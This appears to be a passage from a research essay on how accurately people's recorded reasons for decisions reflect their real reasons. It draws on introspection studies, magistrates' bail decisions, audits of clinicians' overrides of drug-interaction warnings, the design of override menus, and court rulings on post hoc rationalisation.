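The model scores a home by multiplying its value on each attribute (from 0 to 1) by that attribute's weight and adding the results. Suppose two homes have equally good gardens and the same floor area, but home A's kitchen is better by 0.6 and home B's street is quieter by 0.6. On the renter's stated weights, A gains 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the kitchen and B gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the quiet, so she should choose A. But she repeatedly chooses B in pairs like this. The model can reproduce those choices only with a lower weight on kitchens and a higher weight on quiet. With the fitted weights, A gains 0.06 and B gains 0.30.

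The correlation between her two columns is 0.57. A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated weights rose and fell exactly in step with the fitted ones, and 0 would mean no relationship. Morris and colleagues calculated this correlation for every chooser and averaged the results.

| Choices | Mean correlation | Mean correlation without people who used a single attribute | Share who identified their choice method |
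|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

These figures are high, and they stay high when people who relied on only one attribute are excluded. Those people made up about half of those choosing homes, and they could score perfectly just by naming that attribute. Excluding the attributes that people said they had ignored also made little difference. But the invented renter would score about average in the film study, even though her report would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how much kitchens mattered to her.

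People were less accurate about their method, which is how they turned the weights into a choice. Someone may weigh everything in full, as the model above does, or take shortcuts: going by a single attribute, treating every attribute they care about as equally important, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These possibilities combine into six methods. Guessing would give the right one about 17% of the time. People did two or three times better than that, but more than half still got it wrong. Only 40% had weighed everything in full. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

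### Comparison with observers and experts

The people who estimated someone else's weights saw all of that person's choices and earned more for better answers. Even so, the choosers were more accurate about themselves. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to identify the right method.

This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for crediting people with awareness. The test was stricter than theirs because these observers had seen every choice, not just a general description of the situation.

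Privileged knowledge can come from past experience as well as introspection. A renter may know from past moves that she can't bear small rooms, which no observer could know. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this explanation out, but they think it is unlikely to be the full one, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers with backgrounds similar to the chooser's did no better than others. A correct report is equally useful to someone reviewing recorded reasons whether the operator observed her reasons or worked them out from her past.

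The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the experts expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three experts. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts predicted that 36% would identify the method, which was almost exactly right.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. But none of the personal traits the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, including how much insight people believed they had. An employer therefore can't identify the operators who report their reasons most accurately by asking them how well they know themselves.

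### From a policy to a single decision

Morris and colleagues measured people's policies, meaning the weights that describe their choices across many cases, whereas a log entry is about one case. Suppose a doctor says kidney function matters most when she prescribes a certain drug, and her last hundred prescriptions bear this out. One afternoon she overrides a warning because a pharmacist is holding on the phone, and she enters "kidney function normal". The entry is true and fits her policy, but it isn't why she overrode the warning. The fitted weights could not reveal this, because they are estimated on the assumption that a person uses the same weights in every case.

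The participants also had an easier task than most operators. The table named every attribute, and the later questions covered the same ones. The stakes were low, since participants wouldn't get in trouble for admitting that they had ignored the kitchen. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find influences harder to notice when a table doesn't list them, and that people may hide their social biases or avoid knowing about them.

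The studies also didn't test whether people could detect an influence that they wouldn't regard as a reason. The researchers shuffled the positions of the two homes but didn't ask whether position had mattered. Someone could have favoured the home on the right whenever the two were about equally appealing, as the shoppers favoured the stockings on the right, and still have reported her weights on size and traffic almost perfectly. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by using subtle visual cues known to shift people's choices and seeing whether people can report the shift.

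The participants did well even though they answered general questions after 100 trials, an arrangement Ericsson and Simon distrusted. Perhaps choosing repeatedly among the same nine attributes gives people a rule they can remember. If so, operators who handle a steady stream of similar cases may know their policies better than they remember any one decision.

None of the participants saw an AI recommendation. Researchers could add one as a tenth attribute, vary it independently of the others, and compare its fitted weight with how much people thought they had relied on it. This would be much harder with an ordinary hospital log. If the AI system recommends a lower dose when kidney function is poor, and the doctor lowers the dose in the same cases, the log can't show whether she was following the recommendation or the test result. Someone would have to withhold or alter the recommendation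 in some cases, which would be easier to justify in a simulator than with real patients.

### Professionals' insight into their own policies

Professionals who make the same kind of decision every week should be best placed to know their policies. Magistrates in England decide whether a defendant gets bail while a case is adjourned, and the law sets out what they should consider. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, modelled the decisions magistrates made in invented cases and observed benches deciding real ones. A rule that checks a few facts and bases the decision on one of them predicted the decisions better than either of two models that added up all the facts. For some magistrates, the deciding fact was not one that the law on bail recognises, and magistrates did not report these facts as influential.

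They may not have known, or they may have known and preferred not to admit that they had decided on grounds outside the law. Comparing stated and fitted policies can't show which. An operator who overrides an AI system against her employer's guidelines has a similar motive to be discreet, which the renters in Morris's studies did not have.

Some magistrates may have had no settled policy to report. Eighty-one magistrates from 44 courts judged the invented cases (Dhami, 2004, *Conditional Bail Decision Making in the Magistrates' Court*). Seven of the cases appeared twice with only the name changed, and just a third of the magistrates were consistent, according to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*. All were highly confident in their decisions. If a magistrate grants bail in one case and refuses it in an identical one, any reason she gives that applies equally to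 both is at best an incomplete explanation of her decision.

Of these findings, the court observations most resemble work with an AI system, because someone had already taken a position on each case. Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* found that benches in two courts were "passing the buck", in that earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution or a previous bench were a better guide to their decisions than a full weighing of the case. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A magistrate who explained such a decision by the seriousness of the charge could be citing a true fact and a proper legal ground while leaving out the main influence. A caseworker who follows an algorithm's recommendation could do the same, though people may not defer to software as they do to the police.

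*Simply criminal* found better self-knowledge among burglars. They judged whether homes were occupied, and most could name the cue that mattered most in the model of their own decisions. They reported their reasons in two ways, first describing in their own words what had influenced each judgment and later rating eight cues for all the judgments together. The descriptions matched the models more closely than the ratings did. Ericsson and Simon would expect this, but the two methods differed in timing as well as wording, so free text alone may not explain the advantage.

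Researchers have fitted weights for clinicians in much the same way. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, calculates the relative weight of each cue by dividing the strength of its correlation with the nurse's judgments by the total for all cues. If three cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with her judgments, their relative weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. This simple method can mislead when cues are correlated across patients. A nurse who looks only at blood pressure will appear to give weight to pulse as well if the two tend to change together.

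*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* fitted weights for 28 Irish general practitioners who assessed patients with back pain. The doctors gave more weight to mobility and current pain when judging how severe a case was, and more to the patient's motivation when judging the risk of future disability. So "How much does motivation matter to you?" has no single correct answer, even for one doctor looking at one patient. Fitted weights alone don't show whether the doctors knew this. On average the models accounted for 78% of the variation in a doctor's severity ratings and 71% in her ratings of future risk, so even a doctor who could state her weights perfectly would leave a good part of the variation unexplained.

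### Designing the recording screen

Operators should be asked for their reasons straight after each decision, before they open the next case. Ericsson and Simon's figures imply that a thought held for only a second or two may never reach long-term memory, and the next warning will push it out of working memory. Operators who enter the day's reasons at the end of a shift will mostly record general knowledge about why people override warnings.

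Asking a clinician what she was thinking about when she decided would be better than asking why she did it. She should answer in her own words before she sees the menu of reasons, so that the options can't suggest the answer. The question should be about the specific patient, and "I don't remember" should be an acceptable reply. A spoken note may also contain more than a typed one, since Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that people evaluate and censor their ideas more when they write them down. An organisation that wants a justification can ask for it in a separate field, so that nobody later mistakes it for a memory.

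Any question asked regularly will change how people work. Doctors who know they will be asked about kidney function will start to check it. That may be good for patients, but it makes the entries less useful as evidence of what doctors attend to when nobody asks.

It may also help to ask before the AI output appears. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who received early diagnostic suggestions rated later information as more supportive of their own first diagnosis than physicians who received none. The difference was small, about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the researchers had predicted the opposite effect. If AI output has a similar effect, a doctor who sees it first may sincerely cite evidence that looked stronger because of that output.

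If she recorded her own judgment first, as the EDPS suggests, she could add the two or three facts behind it. After seeing the output, she could record any change and what prompted it. Her first entry could not rationalise advice she hadn't yet seen. With drug warnings, the doctor's order already records her judgment, so she would only need to add the facts behind it. The extra step would take time, and having to explain herself might change her first judgment, probably for the better if the pooled studies are a guide.

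Continuous thinking aloud is impractical in most workplaces. Ericsson and Simon themselves remark that patients would be frightened or confused if their doctors voiced every diagnosis they thought of. A hospital could still have doctors think aloud over a sample of simulated cases and compare what they say with what they enter on the form. Eye-tracking would help to fill gaps in what they say, but *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* notes that a series of glances doesn't reveal whether someone was comparing two things or summing them up.

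## The view that forms and workload determine what gets recorded

Researchers who study clinical warnings tend to worry that what a doctor enters may depend mainly on which options the menu offers, whether the software lets her continue without choosing one, and how many warnings she has already dismissed that day. Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon about a different question, how well people know their own reasons. A doctor who knew her reasons perfectly would still leave a poor record of them if she always clicked the top item to get back to her patient.

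Nearly all the evidence comes from rule-based warnings, which appear whenever an order meets a fixed condition, such as two listed drugs on the same chart. Comparable evidence on the reasons people give for overriding machine-learning tools is hard to find. In 2025, *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reported on MedGuard, a machine-learning tool that looks for prescriptions that don't fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. Its warning rate was 2.28% across 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the warnings. Many rule-based systems burden doctors with far more warnings, but MedGuard's acceptance rate doesn't show why doctors rejected the rest.

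Operators might give more careful reasons if warnings were rarer, but machine learning doesn't guarantee that they will be rare. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 plan for a hospital case study, lists alert fatigue (ignoring warnings after seeing too many) as an obstacle to machine-learning models too. The older findings probably apply to any AI tool that interrupts people often and asks them to pick a reason from a list. They are a poorer guide to long exchanges with a language model, where there is no such list.

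### What the menu lets people record

Wright and colleagues gathered drug-interaction warnings from ten American health organisations for 2016. Clinicians saw about 3.1 million warnings and overrode 91% of them. The organisations' ten menus of override reasons held 177 coded reasons between them, with individual menus ranging from 3 to 100.

No type of reason was available at all ten sites. Promises to monitor the patient or take precautions made up about 40% of all recorded reasons, although only five sites offered them. At the other five, a doctor who intended to monitor her patient had to pick another reason, or none if the software allowed that. The same intention could therefore be recorded as a promise to monitor at one site and as "Benefit outweighs risk" at another.

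Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons into twelve categories and found that three covered 78% of the entries: monitoring, the warning not being clinically significant, and the benefit outweighing the risk. One site supplied about two thirds of the two million recorded reasons, so the totals largely reflect how that site's staff used their own menu of 16 options.

Half of the 177 options had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used a single list for every kind of medication warning, in some cases because their software allowed only one. As a result, clinicians gave irrelevant reasons for 84,911 overrides, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus". These made up about 4% of the recorded reasons. That figure probably understates how often people clicked without reading, since a random click will often land on an option that sounds right.

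A menu can also lead an attentive clinician to record an override that doesn't reflect disagreement with the warning. In some of these systems, a doctor who agreed with the warning and wanted to stop the patient's older drug could not do so from the warning screen. She had to override the warning, promise to stop the older drug, and then remember to do it. Clinicians recorded nearly 12,000 overrides when they agreed with the warning. They recorded another 51,570 when they weren't ordering a drug, for instance when entering an old prescription into the patient's history.

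Two small experiments tested whether a different form leads the same people to give different reasons. In *Increased appropriateness of customized alert acknowledgement reasons for overridden medication alerts*, Dekarske, Zimmerman and colleagues (2015) had 22 clinicians use both a general menu and one tailored to the type of warning. Over 1,829 warnings, the clinicians gave fitting reasons more often with the tailored menu, but they entered nonsense about equally often with both. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) replaced a free-text box with a menu for 20 prescribers working on simulated orders. The typical prescriber gave three more clinically appropriate reasons with the menu. The researchers also changed the timing and layout of the screen, so the menu may not explain all of the improvement.

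These experiments are good evidence that the form affects the entry, but weaker evidence that a better form makes the entry truer, because the researchers judged whether a reason suited the warning, not whether it was correct. If designers remove every unsuitable option from a menu, even a person who clicks at random will give a suitable reason. An unsuitable reason such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" at least shows that somebody wasn't reading, which a tidier menu would have hidden.

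### Four million overrides

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an extreme volume of warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors there overrode 4.2 million of 4.4 million warnings. On the wards, the software produced more than three warnings for every medicine ordered. Four in five of all warnings concerned duplicate drugs, and many of those were pointless. For example, a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several.

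| Reason picked | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician Approved Override | 43.4% |
| No Overridden Reason Selected | 37.7% |
| Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician Clinical Judgement | 5.5% |
| Physician Addressed | 3.0% |
| All other options and free text | 2.7% |

The menu included the option "No Overridden Reason Selected", so a doctor could fill in the compulsory field without giving a reason. "Physician Approved Override" records only that the doctor overrode the warning. Together, these two entries account for 81% of the overrides.

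Both the number of warnings and the menu could have contributed to this. None of the menu's fixed options gave a clinical reason, so even a doctor who saw one warning a day would have had to use free text to record that her patient had taken both drugs safely for years. The study can't separate the effect of the workload from the effect of the menu.

Its figures show that some entries were wrong. Doctors picked "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction warnings, so they must have given that reason at least 19,510 times for other kinds of warnings.

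Most of the few free-text entries were nonsense, and some of the readable ones were no more informative than the menu options ("allowed by doctor"). But one doctor explained that a patient was struggling because his refills fell due at different times, so he had received all his prescriptions that day. This fully explains a duplicate-drug warning, and no menu option gave a similar reason. Free text was also useful in Aaron and Wright's *Cranky comments*, which searched override comments for irritable words to find malfunctioning warnings and found far more such warnings than expected.

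Frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study. A doctor who overrides from habit may have no reason specific to the patient and would then pick a stock phrase, like the scripted reasons that officers enter on police stop forms.

Requiring a reason doesn't ensure that the recorded reason is true. In the Wright study, clinicians gave a reason for about 37% of overrides at the eight sites where it was optional and for every override at the two sites where it was required, but the study has no evidence that the extra entries were true. A short menu doesn't ensure that clinicians will use it, either. Two of the optional sites had menus of only three reasons, and clinicians used the menu for 8% of overrides at one site and 82% at the other. Wright and colleagues had no data on how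 the screens looked, so they could not explain the gap.

### Following 496 overrides into the charts

Menus and alert volumes gave people the opportunity and motive to enter poor reasons, but finding out whether they did requires checking the reasons themselves. Slight and colleagues checked them in the 36 Harvard-affiliated practices, where conditions were fairly favourable. The hospital group had spent years pruning its roughly 5,000 interaction rules to reduce false alarms, and prescribers accepted 40% of the warnings they were free to override.

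Those interaction warnings were also rare. The practices' 1,718 prescribers saw 24,849 of them in three years, or about five each per year. Prescribers also saw other kinds of warnings, and some saw many more than the average, but fatigue from interaction warnings alone can hardly explain how most prescribers behaved.

The researchers excluded prescribers who had seen fewer than 20 interaction warnings and ranked the rest by the share of warnings they had overridden. They then randomly sampled eight overrides from each of the top 62 prescribers, for a total of 496 overrides for 438 patients.

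A pharmacist then read the charts from the date of the warning onwards. To check promises to monitor, she looked for an order for the right test within a set period, from three days for methotrexate to twelve weeks for lithium. A doctor independently reviewed 80 of the charts, and the two reviewers agreed closely.

| Recorded reason | What the reviewers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
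| Will adjust dose as recommended | The recommended dose; if the warning gave none, monitoring and any adjustment needed | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Five half-lives of the newer drug had passed | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with no text | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

Claims about the past held up much better than promises. This is not surprising, since prior tolerance is already a fact when the doctor cites it, while a promise to monitor requires her to do something later, on another screen or another day. The study's detailed results support 63 of the 78 claims of tolerance, although its abstract misleadingly suggests that none had supporting evidence. The check was lenient, however, because it established only that the patient had been on both drugs for long enough, and a patient can take two drugs for months and feel dizzy the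 whole time.

The 36% figure for monitoring would be too low if patients had tests outside the hospital group. Prescribers chose "Will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 overrides, but the researchers did not check 97 of these because they involved drug combinations that the panel had rejected. The rate across all 218 would be 20% if prescribers kept none of those 97 promises and 64% if they kept all of them.

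The blank "Other" entries support the idea that a bad record can conceal a reasonable decision. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had received both drugs together before. The menu had an option for this situation, which the prescriber didn't use. But a possible reason found in the notes may not be the prescriber's actual reason. A long-standing patient's chart contains material to justify almost any prescription, so a reviewer who looks for a reason will usually find one.

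Unexpectedly, the reasons recorded by more senior staff were supported less often. The reviewers found the expected action or evidence for 47% of the staff physicians' overrides (67 of 143), compared with 83% of the nurses' (49 of 59) and 97% of the medical assistants' (33 of 34). Slight and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for the drugs involved or the reasons given. Nurses and assistants may have handled more renewals of established prescriptions, where the reason "already tolerated" is usually true.

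### A sample of the heaviest overriders

The 62 prescribers were not typical. People who override nearly everything may also choose their reasons with less thought, in which case their colleagues would have kept a larger share of their own promises to monitor. For example, if the heavy overriders made a quarter of these promises and kept 36% of them, while everyone else kept 68%, the rate for the whole organisation would be 60%.

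For claims of prior tolerance, the bias could be in the opposite direction. One doctor may override more warnings than her colleagues because she has many elderly patients who have been stable for years on the drug combinations that trigger them. Her claims of tolerance would be true more often than average, so the 81% would be too high for everyone else.

Because the study took eight overrides from each person, a prescriber with 20 warnings counted as much as one with 200. The results therefore describe the habits of 62 people better than they describe the contents of the log. Heavy overriders are a sensible group for an auditor to check first, but the 36% figure does not represent how often doctors in general keep their promises to monitor.

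### "Inaccurate warning"

*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined one menu option in the intensive care units of a large American teaching hospital. Clinicians there could override a warning without explanation or pick one of six reasons. If they picked one, the software did not let them add a comment.

Over five months, only 22 of the 493 clinicians ever recorded that a warning was inaccurate, and they did so for 268 of the 26,501 overrides. The resident who used this option most chose it for only 39% of their overrides. Clinicians seem to have chosen it deliberately, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the workload view. A reason that people rarely choose may be more informative than one they choose by default.

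Reviewers then judged the 93 of these overrides that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions, and found 61 appropriate: 21 of 30 for doses, 40 of 48 for allergies, and none of 15 for interactions.

The zero depends on what "inaccurate" means. The reviewers counted overriding an interaction warning as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. By that standard, a warning about a real interaction is almost never inaccurate. The researchers give one example of an exception, a warning that an antacid will reduce the absorption of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin when the patient is receiving ciprofloxacin intravenously. Most of the 15 warnings concerned drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have discounted the risk because intensive care staff watch their patients so closely.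 A clinician may have chosen "Inaccurate warning" as the closest option to "This doesn't matter here". That is a guess, because the researchers could not interview anyone at the time of the override.

The allergy overrides show a milder mismatch. In 30 of the 40 that the reviewers approved, the patient had already tolerated the drug, so "Patient tolerated before", which was on the same menu, would have been a more exact reason. Calling the warning inaccurate was defensible if the patient didn't have the allergy, but someone who only counted the codes would have missed that these patients had tolerated the drug.

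### Good decisions with poor reasons

In most studies, reviewers judged most drug-allergy overrides appropriate, which is some evidence that clinicians were not dismissing those warnings blindly. Among the individual studies listed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share judged appropriate ranged from 83% to 100% for drug allergies and from 0% to 84% for drug interactions. The 0% comes from the 15 intensive care overrides. (The review's own summary gives wider ranges, apparently because it mixes in some figures for how often clinicians overrode warnings.) At the Saudi hospitals, by contrast, reviewers approved only 23 of 37 overrides of one kind of allergy warning and 16 of 37 of another.

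High rates of appropriate overrides are reassuring for patients, but they don't show that clinicians were paying attention. If 95 of every 100 allergy warnings are false alarms, a doctor who overrides all of them without reading them will be right 95% of the time.

The rates show even less about the recorded reasons. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate, but doctors there usually entered "Physician Approved Override" or explicitly refused to give a reason, so the record contained almost nothing about why they made their decisions.

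"Appropriate" also has no fixed meaning. The review lists two studies of outpatients over the same three years, with several researchers in common. Reviewers judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate in Slight's study and 12% in the other. Doctors' decisions are unlikely to have differed that much, so the criteria and the samples probably explain much of the gap. In many of these studies, reviewers also considered the doctor's stated reason when judging the override. Where they did, a doctor could improve her score by picking a respectable reason without changing her decision, so the score is not an independent check on the reason.

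### Notes compared with what doctors did

Reviewers who check a reason against the chart are comparing two records that the same doctor may have written. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, instead compared the chart with what happened in the consultation. Trained observers followed nine emergency doctors in specialist training through 180 consultations in two hospitals. They recorded audio and ticked off each part of the physical examination as the doctor performed it. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time.

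The researchers focused on two sections of the notes. One lists which of 14 body systems the doctor asked about, such as the heart or the digestive tract, and the other lists the body parts she examined. American rules had tied payment to these sections since the 1990s, and software can fill in much of the text automatically.

The doctors' notes typically said they had asked about 14 body systems, but the recordings confirmed five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Much of the excess came from a stock phrase saying that all other systems were normal, which doctors used in more than half of their notes. When the researchers disregarded that phrase, they could confirm 54% of the systems. Observers confirmed 53% of the physical examination entries that described something they could have seen.

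An unconfirmed entry isn't necessarily false. Most of the observers were students, who may have missed a quick examination, and doctors may have gone back to a patient when no observer was with them. The sample was also small. Twelve doctors took part, but three withdrew their data, citing privacy, after they learned what the study was for, so the remaining records may be more accurate than doctors' records usually are.

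For recorded reasons, the pattern of errors matters more than the overall percentages. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, in only 3 of 55 cases did the notes describe an abdominal or genital examination that observers hadn't seen, compared with 27 of 33 cases for examinations of the ears, nose or throat. Doctors seem to have examined what the complaint called for and then filled in the rest of the notes from a template or out of habit.

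Override reasons may follow the same pattern, with better entries where the operator thought the decision was important. Berdahl and colleagues tested factual accuracy, such as whether a recorded examination took place, so their results can't show whether doctors gave true reasons for decisions. They do show that clinicians readily sign text that takes little effort to produce. A language model that drafts a plausible reason for the operator to approve would reduce that effort further. Having a scribe prepare the notes didn't solve the problem in this study. Observers could confirm 37% of symptom entries with a scribe and 40% without one.

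### Tying the reason to an action

In most of the systems that Wright and colleagues studied, choosing "Will monitor" only recorded the intention, and the doctor still had to order the test. Only one of the ten sites let clinicians order precautions from the warning itself, and only for a few interactions.

Wright and colleagues propose warnings that let doctors take the relevant precaution directly. A warning about two drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm would include a button to order a heart tracing. A warning about warfarin would show the patient's latest clotting result and let the doctor order another test or change the dose. If the precaution was already in place, the warning would not appear. They are especially concerned about reasons such as "Defer to pharmacist", because the software did not necessarily pass the matter on to anyone. Clinicians used reasons in this category 52,886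 times. In the proposed design, the doctor would have to name the person responsible, and that person would have to approve the order.

Linking recorded reasons to the actions they promise would remove much of the need to trust the operator's promise. If picking "Will monitor" places an order for a blood test, the event log contains the order, and a reviewer only has to check that somebody drew the blood. It would remain just as uncertain whether the prospect of monitoring persuaded the doctor to prescribe.

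Designers have been slow to let clinicians act directly from a warning, and they have sometimes removed that option. The hospital in the intensive care study once had software that offered to delete an allergy from the record as soon as a clinician said the patient didn't have it. The commercial system that replaced it had no such prompt, and clinicians corrected only one of the 48 allergy records behind the warnings they had called inaccurate. The other 47 could set off the same warning again. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from 2025, criticises a warning that asks nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, partly because they can't do so from the warning itself.

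Merely offering the action may not achieve much. The warning screen in Slight's study already let prescribers order relevant follow-up tests, but reviewers could not find most of the monitoring that prescribers had promised.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, tested a more forceful version in 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the chart of a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure, a warning appeared with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. The doctor could not continue without accepting the warning, postponing it or giving a reason for overriding it.

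Doctors overrode 742 of the 1,243 warnings and postponed another 182. The reasons they picked most often were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement (283), review the chart (188) or discuss the matter with the patient (179). Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical grounds for waiting. The choice of reasons could also reflect the timing of the warning, which appeared at the start of the visit. A doctor who had not yet spoken to the patient had good reason to do so first. "Never met him yet," one doctor typed. These reasons may well have been sincere, but a warning at the end of the visit would probably have drawn different ones.

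Even doctors who accepted the ticked orders often left them unsigned. They placed the blood test order after 28% of the warnings and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly one warning in eleven led directly to a signed order. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the warnings received care in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not. Some doctors evidently acted on the advice later, outside the warning. A reviewer who counted only orders signed within the warning would have concluded that these doctors had ignored the advice.

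The ticked orders also caused mistakes. In four cases, the patient told the doctor that a drug on the list was an error. One patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug she had never taken, on her visit summary. Her doctor replied that he seemed to have ordered it through a misunderstanding. The event log contained a signed order that matched the recommendation, and anyone reading it would have thought the doctor had considered the recommendation and accepted it.

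Postponing the warning was the only response that didn't require a reason, and in 18 cases the doctor postponed it again at a later visit. Repeated postponement is a likely side effect of any design that attaches work to some responses and not to others. If "Will monitor" generated a blood test order that the doctor had to sign, some doctors would order more tests and others would switch to "Benefit outweighs risk". A hospital that made this change should therefore count both the additional tests and the switches, because a fall in the number of doctors failing to monitor as promised could simply mean that fewer had promised to do so.

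## The view that a recorded reason is a commitment its author must answer for

The fourth view is that a recorded reason is mainly a commitment that other people can hold the operator to, whether or not it describes why they acted. For example, a doctor who overrides a warning and picks "Will monitor as recommended" has promised to monitor the patient, even if she picked it out of habit. Factual accuracy and follow-through then matter more than causal accuracy, and reviewers have a much better chance of checking them.

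### Responsibility as having to answer

Some philosophers understand responsibility as answerability: a person is responsible for something if others can properly ask her to justify it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), connects this to attitudes that depend on a person's judgment about reasons. A colleague can ask a doctor to justify her distrust of a warning, but not her headache, because she ought to give up the distrust if her grounds for it turn out to be bad. She could justify it by giving good reasons for it, even if she didn't know what first caused it.

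In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, separates responsibility from liability. He argues that a person is responsible for an act if she must answer for it to someone entitled to ask, such as a court, and liable to blame or punishment only if her answer fails. Someone who smashes a window to rescue a child from a fire is responsible for breaking it but not liable, because the rescue justifies the damage. On this view, an operator would be answerable to her employer as soon as she overrides an AI output, and her recorded reason would be her first attempt at an answer.

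Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber reach a similar position from psychology. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and much less to guide their own decisions. This view is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often work out their reasons afterwards. They add that someone who gives a reason shows others what she counts as a good ground, and so what to expect from her. If a caseworker rejects a recommendation to detain a man because he has a child at school, her manager can ask why she detained another father the week before.

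Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested part of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. People solved reasoning problems and wrote arguments for their answers. Later, in a deception much like the swapped photographs, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. People seem to examine other people's reasons more strictly than their own. If that is also true of override reasons, having a colleague read and question the entries would improve them more than a longer form would.

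Letting any good justification count is a problem because it allows reasons found after the fact. Suppose a doctor dismisses a warning without reading it, and after a complaint finds in the chart that the patient had taken both drugs safely for years. She can now justify the prescription but not her own conduct, because she didn't know this when she prescribed. A reason works as a commitment only if its author gives it before she knows what she will need to defend.

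### The rule against later reasons

Courts enforce something close to this view when they review official decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to give a utility company's managers the same terms as other shareholders when exchanging shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Commission believed that settled court rulings on the duties of people in positions of trust required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. Government lawyers also defended the decision by citing the Commission's own experience, but the Court would judge it only on the grounds the Commission had used. The Commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result on new grounds, and won in 1947.

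The Court applied the rule to a far larger decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017, the acting head of the department ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation, after the Attorney General advised that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memo with further reasons. The department could either explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen chose not to make a new decision, so the Court limited her to elaborating on the original reasons and dismissed most of what she added as "post hoc rationalization".

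According to the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment, the government had argued that the memo gave the views of the official responsible for immigration policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting on this point, thought the rule should only stop lawyers from inventing reasons during a lawsuit, and that a department head's own later explanation should count. His version would suit someone who wants to know what the department really thinks, while the majority's suits someone who wants officials to give their reasons before they act.

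English courts leave slightly more room for later evidence. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family said that harassment had driven them from their home in Greece, and the council refused to house them, saying it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. When the family went to court, a council officer swore that his real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed even if their account was true. The Court of Appeal overturned the refusal. It said that officials may generally clarify or confirm a stated reason, and may correct a slip such as a missing word, but should not replace the reason with another.

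Nobody in the Ermakov case suggested that the officer had made up his second reason, so the court may well have excluded the reason that actually led to the decision and held the council to an inaccurate one. This makes sense if a stated reason is a commitment, because a family deciding whether to challenge a refusal can only argue against the grounds in the letter. The judges also worried that officials would take less care over their letters if they could change the reasons later.

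### When the stated reason is a pretence

If a stated reason were only a commitment, a court would never need to ask whether it was the real reason. Some judges come close to this position. In 2019, Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that federal judges had no authority to ask whether an official's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", in an opinion quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

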